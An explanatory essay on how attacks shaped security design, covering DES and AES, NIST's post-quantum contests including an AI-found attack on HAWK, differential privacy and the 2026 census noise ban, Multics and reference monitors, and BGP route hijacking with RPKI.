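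DES splits a 64-bit block into two halves. In each of 16 rounds, it puts one half and part of the 56-bit key through a scrambling function, then combines the result with the other half. Anyone with the key could undo the rounds whatever scrambling function IBM's team chose, but the cipher's security depended on that choice.

The central part of the function is eight lookup tables called S-boxes, each of which turns six bits into four. Before each lookup, DES combines six message bits with six key bits by XOR, which gives 0 where two bits agree and 1 where they differ. Someone without the key soon loses track of a message's bits as they pass through the rounds, because unknown key bits affect the input to every table.

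Differential cryptanalysis avoids this problem by tracing the difference between two messages. Suppose the bits headed for the first S-box are 010110 in one message and 100010 in the other, a difference of 110100. If the key bits are 010010, the S-box receives 000100 and 110000. These also differ by 110100, and would with any other key, because the key bits change both messages in the same places. The S-box turns them into 1101 and 1111, which differ by 0010.

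An attacker who doesn't know the key can still predict that last difference better than chance. Of the 32 pairs of inputs that differ by 110100, eight produce an output difference of 0010. Only two would if the table spread its outputs evenly. The attacker looks for a path of likely differences through the whole cipher, then gets the victim to encrypt many pairs of messages that start with the right difference. When two ciphertexts differ as predicted, the pair has probably followed the path, and the attacker can work out some of the key from the last round. In the example, only 16 of the 64 possible inputs could have produced the difference 0010. That leaves 16 possible values for those six key bits, and further pairs reduce the number again.

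IBM's team knew about this by 1974 and called it the T attack. They chose tables in which no input difference produces the same output difference in more than eight of the 32 pairs, a probability of one in four. They also arranged the connections between rounds so that every path passes through an average of at least 1.6 tables per round. The attacker needs to predict about 12 rounds, or 19 tables, so if the tables behave independently, a path succeeds at most once in about 275 billion pairs. The best attack that Eli Biham and Adi Shamir found on the full cipher requires the victim to encrypt about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker.

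IBM did not publish its design criteria for DES because, after talks with the National Security Agency, it decided that they would reveal differential cryptanalysis, an attack that works against many other ciphers. Outsiders suspected that IBM was hiding a trapdoor. Biham and Shamir began investigating the attack in 1988 and first described it publicly in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*. They could break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a PC, and could attack versions with up to 15 of the full cipher's 16 rounds faster than by trying every key.

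DES is good evidence for the view that attack should come first. Its designers could choose good tables because they knew how differential cryptanalysis would exploit bad ones, and outsiders took more than a decade to discover the technique. But differential cryptanalysis is an attack on ciphers built from repeated rounds, so someone had to think of building ciphers that way before anyone could discover the attack.

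DES became obsolete because its key was too short, a weakness Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had criticized since the 1970s. *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Smid, 2021) describes how volunteers with thousands of computers found a DES key in 1997 by trying possible keys one after another for 96 days. The next year, a purpose-built machine found a key in 56 hours.

### A contest to replace DES

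At the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, Miles Smid was responsible for finding a successor to the Data Encryption Standard. The government had already damaged its credibility with SKIPJACK, a secret cipher that it announced in 1993 as part of a scheme for letting officials decrypt messages with a court order. Five invited experts found no significant risk of a shortcut attack on SKIPJACK, but their report persuaded few people. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories found a flaw in the part of the scheme that gave officials access, and Smid wonders whether a larger group of designers would have avoided it.

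NIST held an open contest instead. It had no money for outside research, so it offered the winners the honour of having their cipher become the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) and relied on others to attack the entries.

According to *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001), NIST's call of September 1997 asked for a public, royalty-free cipher with 128-bit blocks and keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits. NIST would judge entries on security above all, then on cost and on qualities such as simplicity. Teams from 12 countries supplied 15 candidates. Several entrants were codebreakers, including Biham, who worked on the finalist Serpent, and Bruce Schneier, who worked on the finalist Twofish. Researchers submitted 37 papers for the last conference, and NIST received 136 sets of comments on the five finalists.

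By the end of the AES competition, nobody had a working attack on any of the finalists. NIST judged all five secure enough and chose Rijndael, by Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, for its combination of security, speed and flexibility.

Daemen and Rijmen had designed Rijndael to resist differential cryptanalysis. Each round puts every byte of the block through a lookup table called an S-box, shifts the rows of bytes, mixes the columns and adds key bits. For any nonzero input difference to the table, the most likely output difference has a probability of 1 in 64, compared with as much as 1 in 4 for a DES table. The shifting and mixing also spread differences so quickly that every path through four rounds involves at least 25 tables, whereas the DES average implies six or seven. A four-round path therefore has a probability of at most (1/64)²⁵, or 2⁻¹⁵⁰. Even an attacker who encrypted all 2¹²⁸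 possible blocks would not expect a single pair to follow it.

This argument is as rigorous as many security proofs, but it covers only attacks that follow a single path of differences. Daemen and Rijmen could not have made it if nobody had discovered such attacks. To measure the safety margin against other kinds of attack, cryptographers attack versions of the cipher with fewer rounds. AES has 10 rounds with its shortest key. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an attack on seven of them, which its model Claude Mythos Preview had found almost entirely by itself. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the attack is 200 to 800 times as fast as the previous best, but the victim would still have to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages.

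### Replacing public-key encryption

NIST later used the same kind of contest for public-key cryptography, because a large quantum computer could break RSA and Diffie-Hellman key exchange. NIST held one contest for new key-exchange and signature schemes, then another for additional signature schemes. A signature scheme lets the holder of a private key sign a message so that anyone with the public key can check who signed it.

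| Contest | Call | Accepted candidates | Later rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | September 1997 | 15 in August 1998 | 5 in August 1999 | Rijndael chosen in October 2000, standard in 2001 |
| Post-quantum, main contest | December 2016 | 69 in December 2017 | 26 in 2019, 15 in 2020 | Four schemes chosen in July 2022, first three standards in August 2024 |
| Post-quantum, additional signatures | 2022 | 40 in July 2023 | 14 in October 2024, 9 in May 2026 | Still running, with 8 candidates left |

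Public-key schemes usually come with security proofs, but many of the new ones rely on problems that few people have studied, and the main reason to think those problems are hard is that nobody has solved them yet. Contests for public-key schemes therefore depend on failed attacks almost as much as the AES contest did. *Reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2* (Liu, December 2025) encouraged researchers to attack the candidates and look for errors in their proofs.

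Three candidates failed late. The first was Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005 that was one of three signature finalists in the main contest. In 2022, Beullens's *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* showed how to find its secret key by guessing a vector and solving the equations that follow from it. Each guess takes about three and a half hours and works about one time in 15, so breaking the smallest second-round version takes 53 hours on average. The Rainbow team had since enlarged that version, and Beullens estimated that breaking the new one would take 256 times as much work, or about a year and a half on the same laptop.

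SIKE, a key-exchange scheme based on a 2011 design, failed more completely. *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2023) notes that NIST advanced SIKE to a fourth round on 5 July 2022. The attack was public by 30 July, when Doge Protocol (2022) alerted NIST's mailing list to it in *Key recovery attack on SIDH*. The program took about 62 minutes on one processor core to break the smallest proposed version, and Castryck and Decru later reduced that to about ten minutes.

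Bob's secret in SIKE is a route between two elliptic curves. He publishes where it ends and where it sends two particular points, because Alice needs those to finish the exchange. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used a theorem from 1997 to turn this extra information about the points into a test of whether a guess about the route is correct. They could then guess a small piece of the route, check it and move on to the next, much as Arbital's imaginary attacker guessed a password one character at a time. The theorem was 14 years old when SIKE's underlying design appeared, and cryptographers took another 11 years to see that the theorem applied.

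### HAWK

HAWK was a candidate in the contest for additional signatures. It was fast, and its signatures took up only 555 bytes. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (May 2026) listed it among the survivors. Its security depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The public key describes an ordinary square grid from an unhelpful angle, and an attacker has to find the rotation that straightens it. The best known method was to search for very short steps between grid points, which becomes exponentially harder as the number of dimensions grows.

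Ludo Pulles, one of HAWK's designers, had already shown with Daniël van Gent that an attacker who found an unexpected symmetry of the grid could use it to recover the key with less computation. They did not know whether anyone could find one. Claude Mythos Preview found one in July 2026, and *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, by Straznickas and Weis, sets out the attack in full. Earlier attacks on this kind of problem had used only one symmetry of the underlying number system, complex conjugation. The new attack uses another, which lets the attacker search in about half as many dimensions.

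HAWK's designers had estimated that an attack on HAWK-512, one of the two versions meant for real use, would take 2¹⁵⁰ basic operations. Straznickas and Weis proved that 2¹⁰⁸ are enough and estimated that about 2⁸¹ would be enough in practice, which is why Anthropic describes the attack as cutting the key strength in half. HAWK-512 would still take too much computation to break, but the attack recovers keys for a smaller version, HAWK-256, in a few hours on a single 96-core server.

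HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Claude found, developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours, using roughly $100,000 of computing. The one researcher who worked with it was not an expert in lattices and mostly helped to organise the project. At one point, an AI agent rejected the central idea as infeasible, but a second agent found a way to make it work. This is a small example of early criticism nearly causing a good idea to be abandoned, though the idea was for an attack rather than a defence.

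The attack needed little new mathematics. Saarinen (2026) wrote in *On AI & Cryptanalysis* that HAWK's team knew most of the ingredients well. Experts apparently missed a way to combine familiar tools, which suggests that two years of review covered less than it seemed to.

### What has to exist before the attacks

Anthropic could demonstrate its attack so convincingly because HAWK's designers had published exact key sizes, a working program, an estimate of how hard each version should be to break, and HAWK-256, which they offered as a challenge. Anyone could check whether the recovered keys produced valid signatures. The designers withdrew HAWK the day after the attack became public. By contrast, the attack on seven-round AES requires far too much computation to run, so two researchers at Anthropic spent nearly a month checking it.

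Attacks can be wrong too. In June 2026 four other cryptographers had published an attack on HAWK that they thought was much more damaging, but it depended on four unproven assumptions. Saarinen spent two days implementing it with help from AI models. A crucial step succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials on a toy version of HAWK and in none of 51 trials on a version twice as large, and he traced the problem to one of the assumptions. He could test the attack this way because both it and HAWK had precise descriptions.

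The contest also needed agreement on what a signature scheme was for. HAWK's designers could have restored its strength by doubling the size of its keys. But people were interested in HAWK because it was more efficient than the alternatives, and larger keys would have removed much of that advantage. RSA, by contrast, had remained useful after better padding made it safe.

Ciphers support Yudkowsky's side about the order of research better than early public-key encryption did. The designers of both DES and AES understood a powerful attack before they settled the details of their ciphers, and used it to choose those details. The contests support a more limited claim, because NIST had to say what it wanted and wait for candidates before it could ask anyone to break them. Researchers who had no candidates, or who disagreed about what counted as a break, would gain much less from copying these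 contests.

They would also have to decide how much failed attack is enough, and the number of years is a poor guide. Rainbow lasted 17 years, but Beullens notes that work on breaking it had largely settled down after 2008, until the contest revived interest. The number of capable people who have examined a scheme and the tools they had matter more. If an AI model can now do in 60 hours what reviewers failed to do in two years, a scheme's record from before such models existed is weaker evidence than it was, and surviving a serious attempt by one of them is stronger evidence.

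NIST could wait for the attacks because people had another cipher to use in the meantime. AES took almost five years from announcement to finished standard, and banks and government agencies kept using DES during that time. In 1999 NIST told agencies that new systems should use Triple DES, which applies DES three times with two or three different keys. It was slow but secure enough to last until AES was ready.

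## Differential privacy, which began with an attack

NIST's contests could begin only once somebody had submitted a scheme for others to attack. In the study of private data, by contrast, one attack ruled out a whole class of systems, including many that nobody had built, and researchers then worked out what a safe system would need.

Differential privacy is a way to publish useful facts about a population without exposing the people in it. For decades the usual method was to delete names and addresses and release the rest. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney, a graduate student at MIT, showed how little this protected people. The agency that insured Massachusetts state employees had given researchers the employees' hospital records without names, but with each patient's ZIP code, birth date and sex. Sweeney paid $20 for the list of voters in Cambridge, where Governor William Weld lived. Six voters had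 Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his ZIP code, so Sweeney could pick out the governor's medical record.

Sweeney later proposed a repair called k-anonymity. The publisher blurs the identifying details, for example by giving a decade of birth instead of a date, until every record shares those details with at least *k* − 1 others. This stops the exact match that exposed Weld. But if all five men in a group have the same diagnosis, anyone who knows that Weld is one of them still learns his diagnosis. The publisher also has to guess which details an attacker can look up. Netflix removed its customers' names before releasing 100 million film ratings in 2006, and two researchers then showed that a few ratings with approximate dates usually single out one subscriber.

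### Rebuilding a database from counts

A more cautious publisher keeps the records and releases only totals. Suppose a clinic has 20 patients, only one of them over 90, and will say how many people in any large group of patients have HIV. Someone could ask about all the patients, then about all those under 90, and subtract one answer from the other to learn the oldest patient's status. The clinic might respond by changing every answer by up to one in either direction, which makes the subtraction useless.

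In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that small errors like these don't protect the patients. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) gives a short version of the argument. The attacker knows everything about the patients except who has HIV, so he can describe any group of them by details such as age and address without naming anybody. He asks about all 2²⁰ possible groups, about a million, then looks for any list of 20 yes-or-no guesses that fits every answer to within one.

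Such a list must be mostly right. Suppose it marks three infected patients as healthy. One of the million questions was about exactly those three. The true count was 3, so the clinic must have answered at least 2, while the list implies 0. The attacker would have rejected the list because of that gap of at least two. A surviving list therefore marks at most two infected patients as healthy and, by the same reasoning, at most two healthy patients as infected. At least 16 of the 20 guesses are right, even if every answer from the clinic was wrong.

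In general, if no answer is off by more than *E* people, the attacker gets at most 4*E* people wrong, so errors of 5% of the database still expose 80% of it. This attack takes 2ⁿ questions for a database of *n* records, which is impossible for even a few hundred people, so Dinur and Nissim also found a practical one. It needs only a number of random questions proportional to *n*, and it finds a list that fits the answers with linear programming, a standard method for satisfying many inequalities at once. The number of wrong guesses is then at most a constant times *E*², so the attacker recovers nearly everything if *E* is much smaller than the square root of *n*. With a million records the square root is 1,000, so if each answer is off by at most 100, *E*² is 10,000 and (leaving the constant aside) the attacker is wrong about roughly one person in a hundred.

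The square root comes from sampling. A clinic could discard a random half of its records and double every count from the other half. Its answers would be off by about √*n* or somewhat more, and no attacker could recover the discarded records, because the answers don't depend on them. That stops reconstruction, but Cohen and colleagues point out that it doesn't ensure privacy, because the answers can still expose everyone in the half the clinic kept.

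### A definition that allows some leakage

According to Cohen and colleagues, the discovery of these attacks "directly led" to the definition of differential privacy three years later. Dinur and Nissim had also noticed that the curator, whoever holds the data, needs to add much less noise if the number of questions is limited. Nissim, Cynthia Dwork and others developed this observation in 2004 and 2005, borrowing their idea of privacy from the definition of secure encryption.

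The analogy only goes so far, because a published statistic, unlike an encrypted message, goes to honest researchers and attackers alike, so one that tells an attacker nothing also tells the researchers nothing. The definition therefore has to say how much leakage is acceptable. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith (2006) supplied one in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*. In the form that Dwork and colleagues (2017) gave it in the journal version, it requires that

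Pr(*M*(*x*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × Pr(*M*(*x*′) ∈ *S*)

- *x* and *x*′ are any two databases that differ only in that one of them includes one extra person.
- *M* is the mechanism, the randomised procedure that turns a database into a published answer.
- *S* is any set of possible answers, and Pr is the probability that the published answer falls in it.
- ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss, a positive number that somebody has to choose. When it is small, e^ε is close to 1 and the two probabilities must be nearly equal.

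In words, no result may become much more or less likely because one particular person is in the data. This holds whatever else the attacker knows, so the publisher no longer has to guess which voter lists or film ratings are in circulation. People may still learn things about Alice. If a study finds that smoking causes lung disease, people who know that Alice smokes will conclude that she is at risk, but they would have concluded the same if she had stayed out of the study.

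The 2006 paper also gives a way to meet the definition. Suppose 40 patients in a database have HIV. Adding or removing one person changes the count by at most 1, which is the count's sensitivity. The curator adds a random number to the count, drawn from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. The distribution's scale is the sensitivity divided by ε. For ε = 0.5, the scale is 2 and the standard deviation is 2√2, or about 2.8. The published figure will be within 6 of the true count 95% of the time.

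With Alice in the database, the chance that the result rounds to 42 is 9.3%. Without her, the true count is 39 and the chance is 5.6%. The first chance is 1.65 times the second, which is e^0.5, the largest ratio the privacy guarantee allows. An attacker who starts out thinking Alice is as likely to be in the database as not can become at most 62% confident either way.

The losses add up, so twenty counts that might all include Alice, each with ε = 0.5, have a total ε of 10. The resulting bound, e^10, is about 22,000, which is hardly a guarantee. To keep the total at 0.5, the curator has to raise the scale of the noise on each count from 2 to 40. Dinur and Nissim's attack had already shown that a tradeoff like this is unavoidable, because accurate answers to enough questions reveal the database.

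The attack contributed this limit, which every scheme has to respect however its designers produce the errors. It did not supply the definition or the mechanism. Adding noise was an old idea, and Dwork and colleagues call Dorothy Denning's 1980 work the closest in spirit to their own. They also credit a 2003 paper by Evfimievski and others with the same worst-case measure of privacy for a narrower kind of system. Dwork and colleagues added the general definition and the rule for matching the noise to the question. Dinur did not co-write the 2006 paper, but Dwork's Harvard CV lists Dinur among those who shared a 2022 award for developing differential privacy.

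### The census dispute

The US Census Bureau was an early user of differential privacy. In 2008, OnTheMap, its online map of where people live and work, became the first large public system to use a variant of the method. Ten years later the Bureau tried a reconstruction attack on tables it had published from the 2010 census, and because of the result it decided to use differential privacy for the 2020 census. As Columbia Gorge News explains, this replaced swapping, in which the Bureau exchanged some records between places.

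Many states and civil rights groups complained that the change had damaged the quality of the census and hurt minority groups most, as Angwin reported when introducing an interview with Dwork in The Markup. The Bureau's system was more elaborate than the example above, but the example shows why small groups suffer. An error of six people is negligible in a city of four million but amounts to 15% of the population in a hamlet of 40.

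A group of Florida students and others also objected on legal grounds. They sued in September 2025, and argued in *Plaintiffs' Response in Opposition to Intervenors' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that differential privacy is a form of statistical sampling and violates the Constitution. They alleged that differential privacy and a method for estimating the number of people in places such as dormitories had deprived Florida of two seats in Congress. Differential privacy can't have done that, because the Bureau added no noise to the state totals that determine how many seats each state gets. The court dismissed the case in February 2026 without ruling on the constitutional question, because the plaintiffs had sued too late, according to Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*. Their next complaint left out differential privacy.

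The government instead gave the critics much of what they wanted. On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce banned "noise infusion" in all new statistical products from the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The department's order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), tells both agencies to prefer coarsening (rounding or grouping) and to withhold figures only as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) says the policy aims to address concerns that noise made statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. The ban also covers swapping, so the Census Bureau can't return to the method it used before 2020.

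The accuracy argument is weaker than it looks. Rounding counts to the nearest ten produces a typical error of about 2.9, almost the same as the Laplace noise in the example, and protects people less reliably. If an attacker knows of 44 patients and isn't sure about Alice, a published figure of 50 reveals that she is a patient, because without her it would have been 40. Dinur and Nissim's theorem also applies to rounded answers, since it depends only on the size of the errors. Desfontaines argues in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that removing the tool leaves the trade-off between accuracy and privacy in place. Johnson and Bowen add in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the order moves the Bureau back towards the standards of the 1980 census, which it had found inadequate by simulating attacks.

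The order doesn't override the law that makes census answers confidential, so the Bureau will have to publish less where rounding can't protect people. APDU, an association of people who use public data, expects less privacy, less usable data, or both. Neighbourhoods and rural areas have the most to lose, even though the policy was meant to answer complaints about small communities. In August 2026 the Bureau announced an indefinite delay to the 2025 results of the American Community Survey, its large annual survey of households. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, attributed the delay directly to the order.

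The published 2020 results are unaffected. The Bureau plans to move the survey fully to permitted methods by 2029 and release a trial product for the 2030 census in mid-2027. The order doesn't apply to companies, and Apple uses differential privacy in all its devices.

The dispute partly supports the Arbital respondent's worry that developers would reject a safety method if its drawbacks were too great. Differential privacy comes with a proof, but the proof doesn't settle how much accuracy a government should give up. Users of a table notice when its figures are wrong, but people whose records an attacker has reconstructed may never find out.

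### Whether a workable idea came first

Someone who favours finding ideas first could reply that data privacy had a workable idea from the start, which was to remove the names. That does work if nobody tries to identify anyone, but so does leaving the names in, so a fair test needs an attacker. The test applied to encryption was whether the method withstands the weakest attacker worth considering. Removing names passes that test, because the weakest attacker here is someone who reads the file and has no other information about the people in it.

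That doesn't support the reply much, because differential privacy did not develop from removing names the way padded RSA developed from plain RSA. Removing names led to k-anonymity, which still releases a record for each person, and Dwork and colleagues started from something else.

Noise is a better candidate for the early idea. Denning and others had proposed it long before Dinur and Nissim, and differential privacy still works by adding it. But nobody knew how much noise was enough, or how to define "enough", and computer scientists had largely lost interest by the 1990s. The attack gave them a reason to ask both questions. If the field's basic idea is that privacy loss can be measured and accumulates with every answer, then the attack came before that idea and helped produce it.

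This history counts against any rule that a field should have its basic ideas before it starts attacking. It counts less against the respondent's proposal, because the respondent wanted researchers to look for deal-breakers, and Dinur and Nissim found one. Their attack was a counterexample on paper, which showed that no scheme can give accurate answers to unlimited questions and keep its records private. To find it, they needed a precise model of a database and its questions, but not a system that anyone believed in.

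The late discovery caused a problem that RSA's padding did not. A server's owner can install better padding for future connections, but nobody can recall a published table. The 2010 census tables were already public when the Bureau attacked them in 2018, and anyone with a copy can try the same attack with better computers and more outside data.

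## Operating systems and the Internet, which were deployed before they were hardened

The first versions of operating systems and the Internet worked so well that they spread around the world, and by the time anyone tried to harden them, other people depended on the parts that had to change. Building first and hardening afterwards was therefore less safe than it might seem, even though the owner of a computer, unlike the publisher of a census table, can install better software later.

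### Computers with more than one user

An operating system runs a computer's other programs and divides its memory and processor time among them. Early computers served one user at a time, so a military centre could keep a secret job apart from the others. By the mid-1960s, manufacturers were selling systems that many people could use at once, as Anderson (1972) recounts in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. Sharing a computer saved a lot of money, and it worked as long as nobody attacked the system. The designers included controls against accidents, such as a faulty program overwriting another user's data, but dismissed the idea that a customer would do this on purpose.

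In 1967 the Pentagon asked for a study of how shared computers could handle classified information. Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation led the task force, whose findings appeared as the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970). The report concluded that existing technology could protect a closed system, where every user had a security clearance and worked at a guarded terminal, but not an open system, which admitted people without clearances over ordinary telephone lines.

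Ware's group wanted manufacturers to build security controls in from the start. But it also asked the Pentagon to lift its ban on shared systems, because it thought designers were "still on the steep part of the learning curve" and needed to operate some of these systems to learn what they couldn't work out beforehand.

### Why the Air Force's advisers rejected patching

James Anderson wrote his study for an Air Force panel that was worried about malicious users, who have legitimate accounts but write programs to take over the operating system. Locks and guards don't stop these users, so the Air Force either cleared every user for the most secret data on the machine or bought separate computers, which the panel thought might be costing it $100 million a year.

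Another approach was to hire a "tiger team" to break into a system, then fix whatever holes it found. Every known tiger team had managed to break in. Anderson thought this was a poor way to make a system secure, because the result depended on who was on the team, and nobody could know whether it had found every hole. If a team failed to break in, the system's security would still be unknown.

That is a much harsher view of failed attacks than cryptographers take in a cipher contest. One reason is that a cipher's description is short enough for every attacker to study all of it, whereas Honeywell's operating system GCOS III, with its supporting software, had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. Its designers had added security checks wherever they seemed useful, so nobody could say where one was missing.

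The panel proposed a "reference monitor", a mechanism that checks each attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program. It consults a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might want to use. The entry might allow Smith's program to read a file but not change it. The mechanism has to meet three conditions:

- No program can tamper with it.
- It checks every access, without exceptions.
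- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

GCOS III failed all three. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the program had to call the operating system to read or print anything. Most of the operating system ran with that check switched off. Even if the operating system itself counted as the checking mechanism, it was far too large to analyse, and intruders had taken it over several times.

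Anderson's panel wanted designers to start with a model, an exact statement of which accesses the system should allow. They would prove that the model gave the required protection, then show that each stage of the design matched it. The model would serve the same purpose as a security definition in cryptography. The break-ins had shown that patching was inadequate, but the alternative came from people thinking about how to organise a computer. The panel's preferred starting point was a machine that already controlled access to memory, partly for reasons unrelated to security.

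### Multics, which had security as a goal from the beginning

Multics was one such system, conceived in 1965 and developed at MIT to let many customers share a computer. Its designers made security a primary goal because those customers might have conflicting interests. When the Air Force proposed a project to improve its security further, Honeywell, which sold Multics, replied that the system was already secure enough.

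Two Air Force officers, Karger and Schell, then attacked Multics. Their *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974) describes weaknesses in its hardware, its software and the procedures for running it. MIT's staff had been keeping their own list of holes, and in February 1974 Saltzer sent out *Revision 6 of the list of Multics security holes*, which listed the verified holes that MIT had not yet fixed.

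Paul Karger and Roger Schell also planted a trap door, a hidden way around the controls, in MIT's development copy. It was harmless unless somebody changed one instruction. Honeywell unknowingly delivered it to the Pentagon with the rest of the software. The published evaluation hinted at the trap door, but nobody found it until about a year later, when it produced an odd error during a security audit at General Motors.

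Karger and Schell still rated Multics well above other systems of the time. They thought the Air Force could use it if every user had at least a Secret clearance, and that it could become secure enough for open use if engineers rebuilt it around a security kernel, the software part of a reference monitor. Honeywell, MIT, the Air Force and the research organisation MITRE began this work. In August 1976 the Air Force command in charge ordered its part of the work to stop, although *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) describes the project as successful and cheap.

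Other teams later built security kernels to the US government's highest standard, including one for the x86 processors used in personal computers. The main manufacturers largely ignored them, saying that customers would not pay for that much security, while customers said that nobody had offered them the choice. Karger and Schell had spent their careers on this approach and were not neutral, but the finished kernels show that engineers could build what Anderson's panel had described, though not that such a system could have competed with cheaper ones.

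### A programming language that prevents one kind of flaw

Multics had almost no trouble with buffer overflows, which by 2002 were among the most common ways to break into other systems. A buffer overflow happens when a program receives more data than it has room for and writes the excess over whatever comes next in memory. For example, a program might reserve 20 bytes for a name and use the next eight to hold the address of the instruction it should run afterwards. An attacker who sends 28 bytes can replace that address and make the program run different code.

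This mistake is easy to make in C, the language of Unix and many later operating systems. C marks the end of a piece of text with a zero byte, and a simple copying routine keeps going until it reaches one. The developers of Multics considered BCPL, an ancestor of C, but chose PL/I. In PL/I, every piece of text has a maximum length, and the program cuts off anything that doesn't fit. Karger and Schell think a programmer would have to work hard to cause a buffer overflow in PL/I, and just as hard to avoid one in C.

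The Multics hardware, as well as the language, helped protect the system from overflows. It would not run data as instructions, and it arranged memory so that an overflow would usually miss the program's own return address.

Modern memory-safe languages go further than PL/I. Rust, for example, checks that a program stays within the bounds of an array and rejects code that might use memory after freeing it, except in passages that the programmer marks as unsafe. A memory-safe language prevents nearly all such errors, whereas a patch removes only one and doesn't stop programmers from making it again. This is good evidence that researchers should look for better basic ideas as well as more holes. But memory safety deals with only one class of flaw. Karger and Schell had found places where Multics did not properly check what a user's program passed to it, and a programmer can forget such a check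 in any language.

The industry could have learned from Multics much earlier, since the Multics developers chose PL/I before C existed. According to Karger and Schell, the makers of smaller computers assumed that a single-user machine needed less protection. The Internet later connected those machines to millions of strangers.

### What the Internet's designers wanted

The US Defense Department's research agency began developing the Internet's basic protocols, the rules by which computers exchange data, in the early 1970s. Clark (1988), in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*, listed what the designers wanted beyond connecting existing networks, in order of importance:

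1. Communication continues when networks or the gateways between them fail.
2. The Internet supports several types of communication service.
3. It accommodates a variety of networks.
4. Different organisations can manage their own parts.
5. It is cost-effective.
6. Connecting a computer takes little effort.
7. The operators can account for the resources people use.

David Clark, who helped design the Internet's protocols, stressed that ranking the design goals differently would have produced an entirely different network. The designers expected military use, so they put the network's survival first and accounting last, since an army at war cares more about getting messages through than about who pays for them.

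The list doesn't mention security. In a 2013 commentary, Clark found this odd and had trouble reconstructing what the designers had been thinking. The 1988 paper doesn't discuss the possibility that someone might cause failures deliberately, although surviving failures could count as a kind of security. When Clark drew up requirements for a new Internet around 2008, he put security first.

### How a false route diverts traffic

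By March 2025 the Internet consisted of about 77,600 separately run networks. They use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which dates from 1989, to tell each other which addresses they can reach. A network announces its block of addresses to its neighbours, and they add themselves to the route and pass it on. BGP itself does not check whether the first network has any right to those addresses.

IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (2026) opens with an incident from February 2008, when Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan. YouTube was announcing a route to a block of 1,024 addresses, and Pakistan Telecom announced a route to 256 of them. When two routes cover the same address, routers choose the one for the smaller block. Pakistan Telecom's announcement spread beyond Pakistan, and for about two hours networks around the world sent YouTube's traffic to Pakistan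 Telecom, which discarded it. Some thieves have announced false routes on purpose to steal cryptocurrency.

Engineers recognised the general problem long before 2008. Around 1996, McCurley wrote in *Cryptography and the Internet* that a large effort was under way to "bolt on some security". Two researchers had just proposed digital signatures for a protocol that chooses routes inside a single network. Signatures help less in protocols like BGP, where each router passes on conclusions drawn from its neighbours' messages, because a signature can prove who sent a message but not that the sender's information was correct.

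Researchers published a design for signing every step of a BGP route in 2000. The simpler system now in use, the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), became an Internet standard in 2012. In RPKI, the holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record that names the network allowed to announce the block and the smallest part of the block that network may announce separately. Other networks can then check each announcement against these records, which is called route origin validation. If YouTube had published such a record in 2008, any network that checked would have rejected Pakistan Telecom's announcement.

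### How much of the Internet is protected

Most routes now have a signed record, but far fewer networks check the records.

| Date | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | IPv4 routes with a record | Just over half |
| February 2026 | IPv4 routes that match a record | 60.3% |
| February 2026 | Places tested where networks reject invalid routes | 26.6% |
| October 2026 | Routes with a record | 70% |

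IPv4 is the older and more common kind of Internet address. The first figure comes from *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory and Snijders, 2024), and the two for February 2026 come from APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026). The last figure is IPinfo's count, which was 54% a year earlier.

The 26.6% figure understates the benefit, because many large networks check routes, and other networks' traffic passes through them. According to Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*, invalid routes rarely reach more than a third of the Internet.

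The remaining gaps can also hide an attack from its victim. *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a network A whose neighbour B checks routes. B discards a false route, so A receives only the genuine one. But A's traffic later passes through C, which has accepted the false route and sends the traffic to the hijacker. C would have misdirected the traffic even if B had not checked routes, but A's operators might then have noticed the false route in their own list. Chen and colleagues found 318 well-supported incidents of this kind in two months of 2025, although some looked like careless engineering rather than attacks.

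RPKI also checks only whether the right network is at the end of a route, so an attacker can put that network's number there and invent the rest. A newer kind of record lists each network's legitimate providers, which helps other networks recognise implausible routes, but APNIC's *rpkis 2025 year in review* (2026) found such records for only about 0.5% of networks.

### Why the repair took so long

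Publishing a record is easy and carries little risk. Rejecting routes is harder, because a network that rejects routes by mistake cuts off its own customers, and APNIC lists that fear among the reasons operators delay. Mistakes in the records can also cause outages. Kentik reports that an error in a record for North Korea's four routes took the whole country offline.

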